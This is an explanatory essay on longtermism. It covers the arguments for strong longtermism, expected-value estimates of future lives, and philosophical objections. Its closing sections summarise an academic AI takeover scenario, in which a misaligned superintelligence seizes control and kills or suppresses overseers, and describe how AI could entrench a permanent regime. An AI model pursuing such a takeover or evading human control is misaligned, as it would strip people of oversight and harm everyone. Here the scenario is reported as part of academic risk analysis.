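# Longtermism, suffering risks and the value of steering the transition to advanced AI

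## What does longtermism claim?

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well should be a major concern today. A small group of philosophers, many of them at the University of Oxford, developed it over about the past twenty-five years. Two of them, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, coined the word around 2017. It is one of the main motives behind organised efforts to prevent human extinction. Many of its defenders also conclude that influencing the arrival of advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) is among the most valuable things anyone can do.

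In its modest form, longtermism rests on three claims: future people count morally, there may be very many of them, and people alive now can affect how their lives go or whether they exist at all.

The claim that future people count means that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens, as MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) hold in *The moral case for long-term thinking*. Economists routinely discount future money, partly because later generations will probably be richer and will need each extra pound less. Longtermists accept this, but object to discounting welfare itself merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today would weigh as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which would be hard to justify to the people who would die. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has offered a limited defence of discounting welfare,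 on the grounds that common-sense morality lets us favour our kin and each generation is more distant kin than the last. But kinship fades quickly, and nobody is noticeably closer to people born in 5,000 years than to people born in 50,000, so this seems to support a discount that levels off rather than one that shrinks the far future to nothing.

There could be many future people, because humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammalian species. Recorded history covers only about 5,000. The claim that we can influence the long-term future is the most contested of the three. MacAskill and colleagues list several ways to do so, including reducing the risk of extinction, preventing climate change, guiding the development of AI and investing money for later use. Extinction is the easiest case to understand because it is permanent.

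### The modest view and the strong view

Most academic work now defines longtermism much as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) do in *Essays on Longtermism*, as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority of ...". Because the wording is "a" key priority rather than "the" key priority, a person can accept it, want governments to spend far more on preventing pandemics, and still think that relieving poverty is just as urgent.

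Strong longtermism is a more demanding view, which Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. They define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or an individual spends money that could go to any cause, and which career an individual chooses. In these decisions, they claim, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the next hundred years.

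Strong longtermism is a comparative claim. Greaves and MacAskill think we can do many times more good for the far future than for the present, even if the good we can do now is large. Their claim doesn't have to hold for every choice a person makes. David Thorstad, a persistent critic of the view, argues in *The scope of longtermism* that it fails for most of our decisions. A strong longtermist could accept much of his argument and still apply the claim to decisions about money and careers.

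### Expected value

The "benefits" here are expected benefits. Nobody knows how the year 5000 will turn out, so longtermists usually compare actions by their expected value. To calculate it, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results.

Suppose a charity can fund one of two projects. A clinic will save 10 lives for certain. A vaccine programme has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The clinic has an expected value of 10 lives, and the vaccine programme has an expected value of 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20 lives. By this measure the vaccine programme is twice as good, although it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Some readers will find that uncomfortable, and more so as the chance gets smaller and the possible benefit gets larger. Longtermist arguments often involve small chances of enormous benefits.

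Expected value also depends on what makes an outcome good. Greaves and MacAskill begin with the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the greater its total welfare, so adding happy lives is good. They admit that this view is controversial and argue that their conclusion does not require it.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) shows how much the total view can matter. Bostrom asked what a utilitarian should think about sudden extinction if our obligations are primarily towards people who exist already or will come to exist. On that assumption, extinction is bad because it cuts an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion or so lives then under way. He placed this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, provided that nobody then alive would survive long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. On the total view, extinction is also bad because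 it prevents every happy life that would have followed, and those lives could outnumber the present population many times over.

### What is good and what one ought to do

Philosophers distinguish axiological claims, which are about how good or bad things are, from deontic claims, which are about what someone ought to do. For example, a surgeon who kills one healthy patient and gives the organs to five dying ones may produce the better outcome, but nearly everyone thinks the surgeon ought not to do it. Only utilitarians and others who judge acts purely by their consequences can move from "best" to "ought" without further argument.

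Readers who miss this distinction will think longtermists are claiming more than they are. Beckstead's Rutgers doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argues that what "matters most" is the long-run path along which our descendants develop. This claim is axiological, because Beckstead uses "matters" only for good and bad consequences and sets other moral considerations aside.

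Greaves and MacAskill also defend a deontic version of longtermism, which is about what we ought to do. Thornley's précis of their paper, *Summary*, sets out the principle they use to argue for it. If some actions have much better effects than all the others, require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent, and violate no serious moral constraint, then the agent ought to perform one of them. Greaves and MacAskill think that giving money to prevent pandemics or to guide the development of AI meets all three conditions.

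The conditions also mean that the principle cannot justify violating people's rights for the sake of the far future, and that it no longer applies once the sacrifice becomes large. Someone might still reject it because they think we owe more to our children or our compatriots than to strangers, however many strangers there are. Some people argue for a duty to the future on different grounds. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that we inherited the work and sacrifices of earlier generations, cannot give anything back to them, and so owe something similar to later generations.

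### Existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the field its central term, "existential risk", which it defines as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition covers human extinction and some futures in which many people remain alive.

A Nazi-style empire that lasted for a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom classes it as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover. If the empire never ended, it would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, even if humanity survived, because humanity would permanently lose the best future it could have achieved.

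Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point whatever we do, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the catastrophe is dying out early. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological, and Beckstead likewise includes any valuable successors. An extinction risk, in the sense that matters to longtermists, is therefore a risk that humanity dies out and leaves no successors. If our species slowly evolved into another that lived well, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but most longtermists would not count this as extinction in that sense.

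### Advanced AI and misaligned AI

AI that greatly exceeds people at intellectual work is usually called superintelligence. According to Thornley, longtermists care about superintelligence because it would probably be influential and long-lasting, so whatever effect we have on its development is unlikely to fade over time.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. It could cause an existential catastrophe by killing everyone, or by leaving people alive with no say in what happens next.

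The definition concerns only what the developers intended. An AI system built to carry out a dictator's wishes would not be misaligned if it did so faithfully, but it might still help make the dictatorship permanent. Thornley asks for more than obedience when he writes of aligning superintelligence "with the right values". Even if developers could get AI to do what they want, some of the longtermist's worries would therefore remain.

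### Where the idea came from

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference is greater between the first two or the last two. He believed most people would pick the first two. If we count only deaths, they are right, because in a world of eight billion people the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill only 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was far greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old, the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and the survivors of the lesser war could start again.

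Bostrom argued in 2003 that utilitarians should care far more about the safety of technological progress than its speed. The vast number of lives that could one day exist in space may give them a reason to hurry, but any delay we can affect is tiny compared with the lifespan of galaxies. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be the utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

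In his 2013 thesis, Beckstead argued that the future may be astronomically valuable and that we can expect some of our actions to shape its course in "not-ridiculously-small ways". He concluded that doing what is best for that course matters most. He preferred this broader aim to the slogan "minimise existential risk", because a civilisation's path can change for better or worse without a catastrophe. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) introduced general readers to existential risk, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) introduced them to longtermism. MacAskill suggested judging a change to the world by how much value it adds while it lasts, how long it lasts, and whether it would have happened anyway.

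Much of this work was based at Oxford, where both of the main institutes have since closed. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, initially for three years, and it lasted nineteen. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, remembers it as among the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world. The essay's subtitle credits the institute with the concept of existential risk, although Bostrom had published his definition three years before it opened.

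According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 and blamed "administrative headwinds". A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times only that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research, and Daily Nous, in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, noted that the faculty had not made its reasons public. It would therefore be rash to treat the closure as a judgment on the institute's ideas.

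The Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, published much of the academic literature on longtermism, including the best-known defence of the view and some of the sharpest criticism of it. Thorstad, who did part of his criticism of longtermism there, later edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett.

Work on the subject has continued since both institutes closed. MacAskill is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation, where the emphasis has moved towards AI. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode from October, he and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss how donors should spend their money during and after an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid progress in AI. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*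 (2026), by the blogger nescio13, a critic of longtermism, quotes a *Sunday Times* interview in which MacAskill expects "a huge unlock of charitable money" from the stock-market flotation of Anthropic, an AI company. nescio13 adds that this depends on people keeping their word.

How to spend such money well depends on two disputes. The first is about which futures we should most try to avoid or bring about. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes the prevailing approach as avoiding futures of roughly zero value, such as those that follow human extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI, and argues for putting effort into making the remaining futures much better. Others would give priority to preventing suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has yet occurred on Earth. The second dispute is about whether work on AI is worth nearly as much as its advocates claim. Their estimates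 depend on assumptions about how much suffering counts against happiness, how dangerous later centuries will be, how seriously to take very small probabilities, and how well anyone can foresee the effects of their actions. Under different assumptions, the estimates may fall a long way or no longer favour the work at all.

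## Why would the far future outweigh the present?

Greaves and MacAskill argue for strong longtermism by estimating the most good that money can do within about a century and some of the good it could do after that. They conclude that the later good is many times larger.

Greaves and MacAskill's claim about value, axiological strong longtermism, is that in our most important decisions, any option close to the best overall (i) is also close to the best for the far future and (ii) does much more good in the far future than in the near future. If both clauses hold, people can draw up a shortlist of options by looking at the far future alone, and most of the value of the options on that shortlist lies there too. Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits against a baseline in which the money is wasted, and they judge an option by the evidence available at the time of choosing (its "ex ante" value).

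### The benefit ratio

Both clauses follow if the largest far-future benefit we can get without net near-term harm is many times greater than the largest near-term benefit we can get. Greaves and MacAskill call this simpler claim the benefit ratio.

Suppose the best option for the near term does 1 unit of good this century, and the best option for the far future does 100 units of good later and no net harm before then. The best option overall then does at least 100 units of good, so any option within 10% of it does at least 90. No option does more than 1 unit of near-term good, so at least 89 of those 90 units must come in the far future. An option that is near-best overall therefore does at least 89 times as much good in the far future as in the near term, and at least 89% as much far-future good as the best far-future option. To get the 89% figure, Greaves and MacAskill have to exclude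 options that do net harm in the near term, because one of those might do even more good later.

To estimate near-term benefits, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria. According to 2020 figures from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, handing out bednets saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on near-term benefits, though they can't rule out that some speculative project would do better. They leave out work on behalf of factory-farmed animals because they don't want to compare species. They also ignore the effects of bednets on the distant future. Bednets might also be the best longtermist option, but Greaves and MacAskill think this would be a suspicious coincidence.

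The far-future side of the comparison needs stronger assumptions. Greaves and MacAskill use expected value and the total view, and treat an extra future life as equal in value to a life saved today. They do not discount future welfare merely because it comes later, and admit that even a modest discount rate of this kind would defeat the argument. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting, but economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

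### How many people are still to come?

Nobody can forecast how long humanity will last, so Greaves and MacAskill look at several benchmarks. Our species has survived for over 200,000 years, which suggests that if natural causes were the only threat, we would last at least another 87,000 years on average. Similar species typically last about a million years. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. As for population, the UN projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

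These figures would look small if people settled other planets, or if there were digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. The Milky Way has well over 250 million rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars. Digital minds, if they are possible, could cross space more easily than we can, live in harsher places and get more conscious life out of the same energy. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from earlier work by Toby Newberry, with rounded figures (10^14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or a hundred trillion).

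| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

Because the scenarios differ by so many powers of ten, almost all of the expected number of future people comes from the largest scenario with any real probability. Someone might be 99.99% sure that humanity will stay on Earth without digital minds, and give a 0.01% chance to biological humans filling the Milky Way. The Earth scenario would then contribute about 10^14 lives to the expected number, and the Milky Way scenario would contribute 10^32, a million trillion times as many.

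Pessimism about the smaller scenarios therefore makes very little difference. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if our forecaster cuts the Milky Way's chance from 0.01% to 0.001%, the total falls by a factor of ten. The estimate depends almost entirely on the probability of the largest future, which is the probability we have the least evidence about. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we know of no scientific obstacle to space settlement or digital minds, so it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen. That seems right, but a forecaster who isn't nearly certain could still choose from a very wide range of small probabilities.

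They deal with this by running the argument on three estimates of the number of future beings. The main estimate is 10^24, which they think any reasonable person's estimate should at least match. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the Solar System scenario without digital minds would be enough to reach it. A one-in-a-billion chance of that scenario would be enough for the low estimate, 10^18. The restricted estimate, 10^14, gives no weight to space settlement, digital minds or any larger population. It is still fairly generous, because it assumes humanity survives for a million years with ten billion lives per century.

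### What $100 buys

A large future matters to our choices only if we can affect it. The effects of most actions probably fade, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that this is often so. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent. On the total view, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a million lives on the restricted estimate and ten quadrillion on the main one.

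Greaves and MacAskill's most easily quantified example is asteroids. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for objects that might hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked over 90% of nearby asteroids at least 1 km across and, in over 99% of the sky, every asteroid at least 10 km across. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by one of these larger asteroids would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and that with warning we could cut that chance by a twentieth, by deflecting the asteroid or preparing shelters and food. On these assumptions, each $100 spent on the survey reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10^-16, or one in two thousand trillion. Multiplied by 10^24 future beings, this comes to 500 million lives.

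That money is already spent, and the remaining work does less good per dollar because the survey was so successful. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth in the next hundred years is now only about 1 in 150 million, and finding the last few large asteroids with near certainty might cost another $1.2 billion.

For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill rely on a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic within a century and got results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill discard the method with the highest results as flawed and take the geometric mean of the other two, so that the larger figure doesn't dominate. This gives a risk of about 1 in 22,000. They then suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1% in relative terms, an absolute reduction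 of about 1 in 2.2 million, or 1.8 × 10^-16 per $100. They consider this conservative, since the cost is at the top of the expected range and a programme aimed specifically at preventing extinction could presumably reduce the risk more per dollar.

The results, in expected lives per $100, are as follows.

| Use of the money | Main estimate (10^24) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
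|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey, already complete | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main estimate, the far future easily outweighs the present. It still does on the low estimate, although finding the remaining asteroids beats bednets by a factor of only about 12. On the restricted estimate, both projects that someone could still fund fall below bednets. Pandemic prevention falls just short, and slightly less cautious inputs would put it ahead. The asteroid search falls short by a factor of more than 800.

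Greaves and MacAskill still say that the benefit ratio holds on the restricted estimate. Of their worked examples, only the much larger figure for work on AI can support this, and they concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. So a reader who accepts the asteroid and pandemic calculations but rules out space settlement and digital minds has to rely on the AI figure, the least measurable of the three.

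They also have a more indirect reply for anyone who doubts all three. A society could pay for research into what would help the far future, or invest its money until a good opportunity comes along. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be paid out over two centuries, and by 1990 the funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. A government might misuse a fund like this, but even a 90% chance of misuse over a century is only about 2% a year, less than investments have usually returned. To defeat the argument, a sceptic would have to make the strong claim that nothing we can do now has much effect on the far future, and that almost certainly nobody will ever find anything that does. Still, saving the money helps only if somebody later finds a good use for it and spends it that way.

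Greaves and MacAskill argue that the same reasoning applies to individuals. A donor with $10,000 can pay for a small share of a large project, and if returns diminish as spending grows, the gift may do slightly more than its share of the good. They make a similar case for a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety research. The donor's chance of making any difference is tiny, which raises the separate question of whether expected value is a sensible guide at such odds.

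All these figures are for the next $100 spent, at a time when very little goes to such work. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney develop this limitation in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, arguing that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism. They reach no firm conclusion about whether the more expansive view that many people have in mind is true. Their chapter and the latest version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper both appear in the 2025 volume *Essays on Longtermism*. The chapter takes the thesis from a 2023 draft of that paper, which words it the same way as the 2021 version.

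### From value to duty

Even if these calculations are right, they show only what would be best. What we ought to do may also depend on constraints, such as other people's rights, and on prerogatives, which permit us to favour our own interests to some extent.

Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that, in the same important decisions, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and does most of its good there. Greaves and MacAskill argue for it on the grounds that duties are sensitive to stakes. For example, you should lie if it would save a friend's life, and in wartime people may have to give up luxuries, or life with their families, that they could normally keep. The underlying idea, which Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle in *Staking Our Future*, is that when enough value is at stake, ordinary constraints and prerogatives become insignificant in comparison,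 and we ought simply to do what is best.

Mogensen was responding to a 2019 version of the paper. By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill relied on their narrower principle, which applies to actions that require little sacrifice and violate no serious constraint. That principle is compatible with an absolute ban on torture, or an absolute permission to save one's own child. They also deny that their view could have justified the guillotine, arguing that France could have reached liberal democracy without the Terror. They add that even if there is a limit to how much people are morally required to sacrifice, rich societies are nowhere near it.

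The narrower principle still faces an objection from a case of T. M. Scanlon's, which Mogensen uses against the original principle. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. The viewers' enjoyment is worth something, so with enough viewers its total value should exceed the harm to Jones. We can make the stakes as high as we like by adding viewers, but it still seems, as many people think, that we ought to free Jones.

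Mogensen argues in small steps that freeing Jones may not be the better outcome, even if we should free him. Relieving a large crowd of pain slightly milder than Jones's would be better than relieving Jones alone. Relieving a much larger crowd of pain slightly milder than that would be better still, and so on, until we reach a vast audience of irritated football fans. If a chain of improvements from B to A always makes A better than B, then keeping the match on air is better than freeing Jones.

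Mogensen thinks the same chain can't show that we *ought* to leave him there, because even if we ought to choose A over B and B over C, it doesn't follow that we ought to choose A over C. He borrows an example to show this. You ought to divert a runaway train towards one woman, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill five people. You also ought to let the train kill the five rather than push somebody into its path who will survive with terrible injuries. But if the woman you could push is the same woman the diverted train would kill, it is false that you ought to divert the train rather than push her, because being pushed is better for her and worse for nobody.

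### If nobody is better off

The case of Jones is useful against the Stakes Principle, but Mogensen thinks longtermism faces a more important difficulty, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on which sperm meets which egg, and small accidents of timing can change that. Anything that changes society for centuries will therefore change who exists. If we improve the lives of people in the year 3000, those people will not be better off than they would have been, because without our efforts they would never have existed.

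Mogensen imagines a woman, Hiroko, with an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. (He assumes that blindness makes a life go less well, and invites readers who disagree to substitute something that does.) Mogensen accepts that waiting would be better, but he doubts that Hiroko has a duty to wait. If her only alternative were to have no child, she could permissibly have the blind child. If she were choosing between a sighted child and no child, she could permissibly have none. It is hard to see why adding the option of a sighted child would make it wrong to have the blind child.

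Mogensen doesn't claim that this proves his point, because permissions can fail to be transitive too. He wants those who think Hiroko must wait to explain why. The reason can't be that waiting is such a small sacrifice for her, because he stipulates that she would be equally content with any of the options. Elizabeth Harman suggests that conceiving now would harm the child, while waiting would provide similar benefits without the harm. Mogensen thinks this explanation also fails, because a doctor who can save only one of two patients has no duty to choose the one who will recover without pain.

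Hiroko's choice involves one child, but longtermists are concerned with trillions, so Mogensen imagines the choice repeated. If Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, then presumably she may do so repeatedly, and may decide in advance to do so every time. With enough repetitions, the difference in value grows as large as we like.

A defender of the Stakes Principle has good reason to resist this step. It is permissible to walk past one charity collector, but it is much less clear that it is permissible to resolve to walk past every collector for the rest of our lives. If stakes can create duties at all, each choice in a series can be permissible without the whole series being permissible.

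Mogensen offers a possible explanation of how so much value could fail to create a duty. Following the philosopher Joshua Gert, he separates a reason's power to *justify* an action from its power to *require* one. You may break a lunch date to save a stranger at great risk to yourself. You may also stay at home playing video games rather than take that risk, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games. The chance to save the stranger can therefore justify much more than it can require. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of a possible future person can justify actions but never require them. People could then devote themselves to the far future even if they seriously neglected their other duties, but they wouldn't have to.

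He adds that a life full of suffering may be different, since many people think it would be wrong to knowingly create one. On that version of his view, we could still have a duty to prevent a future full of misery. His objection applies to making good lives better, or replacing them with different, happier ones.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this line of thought would also undermine our duties about climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who aren't yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who they are. If we owe nothing to people whose existence depends on our choice, then concern for their welfare gives us no duty to cut emissions. Greaves and MacAskill find that clearly wrong, and most readers will probably agree. The reply shows that Mogensen's view has problems well outside longtermism, but it doesn't refute the view. Someone could base climate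 duties on fairness, or on the difference between causing damage and failing to provide a benefit, since a donor who doesn't pay for an asteroid search hasn't caused any damage.

### If small benefits don't add up

*Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (Heikkinen 2022) starts from a doubt about adding up benefits across people. Fully aggregative views always allow this, so enough headaches can outweigh a death. Partially aggregative views allow it only when the harms are of similar seriousness. Ten people facing severe disability might outweigh one person facing death, but no number of headaches could. Other views never allow it and require meeting the strongest individual claim, however many people have weaker ones. Heikkinen calls any view that restricts adding up "anti-aggregative" and thinks strong longtermism conflicts with such views in two kinds of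 case.

In one of Heikkinen's examples, Lisa has $1 million that she must spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat a million people for minor ailments over several centuries. On an anti-aggregative view, she should save the life. Heikkinen thinks a strong longtermist would choose the foundation, though he grants that the 2021 version of the thesis may not cover her choice because it focuses on money that can go to any cause. He suggests that preventing extinction has the same structure. Coming into existence may benefit a person, but perhaps less than escaping extreme poverty does, so humanity's survival, like the foundation, would provide moderate benefits for a very long time.

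In his other example, Sarah can give $1 million either to GiveDirectly, which will certainly help about a thousand poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has a tiny chance of helping an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen thinks we should judge each person's claim by that person's prospects at the time of choosing. He takes an argument for this from Johann Frick, who compares two vaccines for a million children. One leaves every child with a 1% risk of death. The other is certain to kill 10,000 identified children and save the rest. About 10,000 die either way, but the first vaccine seems clearly preferable because no child faces certain death. If a tiny chance of being helped gives a person only a weak claim, Sarah should help the poor households.

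This reasoning can lead to absurd results at the extreme. Mogensen points out that if identified people always came first, we would have to treat one dying patient rather than vaccinate a whole population, even if the vaccine would save trillions. Heikkinen agrees that nobody should accept this, so he stipulates that Sarah's longtermist option has a higher expected value, but not overwhelmingly higher.

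That stipulation weakens the example considerably, since Greaves and MacAskill usually do claim an overwhelming advantage. On their low estimate, preventing pandemics beats bednets by about 8,000 to 1. Sarah's case fits the 12-to-1 advantage of the asteroid search much better. Lisa's case doesn't depend on the margin in the same way, because the problem there is how little each person gains. It applies to extinction only if Heikkinen is right that existence is a lesser benefit than escape from poverty. It is much weaker where the future harms would be as grave as any today. He notes that longtermists who accepted his objection might turn towards preventing extreme suffering, though each possible victim might still have only a tiny chance of benefiting.

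Greaves and MacAskill think anti-aggregative views would excuse people from duties they clearly have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a voter, and someone deciding whether to cut their carbon emissions could each expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, yet at least some of them plainly have a duty to act. Heikkinen has a good answer, at least for partially aggregative views. On these views, small benefits count unless they compete with somebody's life, so you should vote unless voting means leaving a person to die. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that their examples may differ in this respect from a choice between the near and the far future, since nobody in the examples gives up a chance to save many identified people.

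Later work has not settled the matter. Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* finds a conflict whether we judge claims by people's prospects beforehand or by how things turn out. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* argues that longtermism is also largely incompatible with contractualism, the view that we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. But Francis's *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024) defends a form of partial aggregation on which we should sometimes prevent small risks of serious harm to very large numbers of people. That would help longtermists in cases like Sarah's, but not in cases like Lisa's, where the benefits are small.

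Heikkinen's objection, if it succeeded, would weaken longtermism more than Mogensen's would. Mogensen leaves donors free to support the far future. On an anti-aggregative view, it might be wrong for them to do so while people with stronger claims go without help, even if the money would do the most good there. Heikkinen doubts that longtermists can adjust their view to avoid this, because the adjusted view would support hardly any of their projects. He thinks they should instead argue that anti-aggregative views are mistaken.

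## Why might the arrival of advanced AI fix the long-run future?

Most actions seem to matter less as time passes. A Roman official who repaired a bridge could expect it to benefit travellers for a few generations, but he had no reason to think it would make the fifty-first century any better. According to what Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis, the expected difference in value between our options shrinks so quickly over time that near-term effects usually determine which option is best. If this were true of every decision about how to spend money, strong longtermism would be false, however many people will live in the future.

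The hypothesis is about effects we can expect. Repairing the bridge probably changed who met whom, and so who was born, and those changes may still be spreading. But the official couldn't have known whether they would do more good than harm. Greaves and MacAskill argue that some expected effects don't wash out, and that the development of AI offers examples.

### Persistent states

Their argument uses the idea of a persistent state, a condition of the world that we can expect to last extremely long once the world enters it. There must be at least two such states, one much better than the other, and the world must be in neither yet but able to settle into one in the foreseeable future. If an action then changes the odds of which state the world settles into, its expected effects will not wash out.

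Suppose one state is better than the other by 10 units of value per century, and whichever we enter will last a million centuries. Raising the chance of the better state by one in a million is then worth 10 units, as much as making a single century 10 units better for certain. If the states lasted only 100 centuries, the same change would be worth 0.001 units, so its value depends heavily on how long the states last.

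Human extinction fits this structure, and many people have thought it unique in having predictable effects that last so long. MacAskill disputes this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the cosmos. On these figures, the chance that our extinction would leave the region empty for good is below 25%. If we expect the replacements to be as good as we would have been, preventing extinction is therefore perhaps 75% less valuable than it would be if nobody would replace us.

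These probabilities are little more than guesses, but the argument also applies to AI. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. To think this a disaster for the long run, we have to judge that its civilisation would be worse than ours. If we can make that judgment, MacAskill sees no strong reason why we couldn't also judge between a future dominated by the United States and one dominated by China. He thinks human futures could differ enormously in value, even if they resemble each other far more than they resemble an AI's.

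### How AI could create a persistent state

Lock-in is the process by which institutions, values or power become fixed for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it by a drop in uncertainty, in which some important feature of the long-run future goes from having many possible outcomes to having only a few likely ones. This definition includes cases where a ruler could give up power but never will.

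Greaves and MacAskill describe a takeover scenario in which developers build AI at about the human level, it designs better and better versions of itself, and it soon becomes superintelligent. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a misaligned system would have reason to take control and to kill or permanently suppress the people who might stop it. Greaves and MacAskill do not defend each step, and a critic could doubt that self-improvement would be so fast or that one system would become so much more capable than the others.

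The universe could still be populated after an AI takeover. Even a system whose only goal was to make paperclips, as in Bostrom's example, would have reason to settle other star systems and run a huge workforce of AIs there. If those workers were digital minds, the value of the future would depend heavily on how well their lives went.

A human regime could also use AI to make itself permanent. Finnveden and colleagues list what has brought governments down, including foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies and rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. A country that developed superintelligence well before its rivals might face no country able to defeat it. Its AI police could prevent revolts, its AI army would never stage a coup, and its leader could hand power to an AI trained to share his goals. MacAskill adds that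 the regime might not need to watch its citizens, because most of them would probably be AIs designed to support it.

Ending death would probably matter less than having loyal enforcers. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators fall for other reasons.

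Whoever is in charge, the arrangement lasts only if some AI keeps the same goals for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this will be technically feasible once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Today people can leave behind little more than written instructions, which don't cover everything. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. An institution with advanced AI could store an artificial mind that understood its founders' aims and consult it about new problems. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

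Stored data can become corrupted, but an institution can find the errors by comparing copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. The errors have to be independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

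A mind that keeps learning may change its goals, as people do, and this is harder to prevent. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision, have AI systems check one another, or ban lines of inquiry that tended to change their views. At the extreme, it could halt all technological and philosophical progress. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence against outsiders solid. They are less sure that anyone can give an AI the intended goals and keep those goals from changing, though they point out that a dominant institution could make do with human-level AI and test it for as long as it liked.

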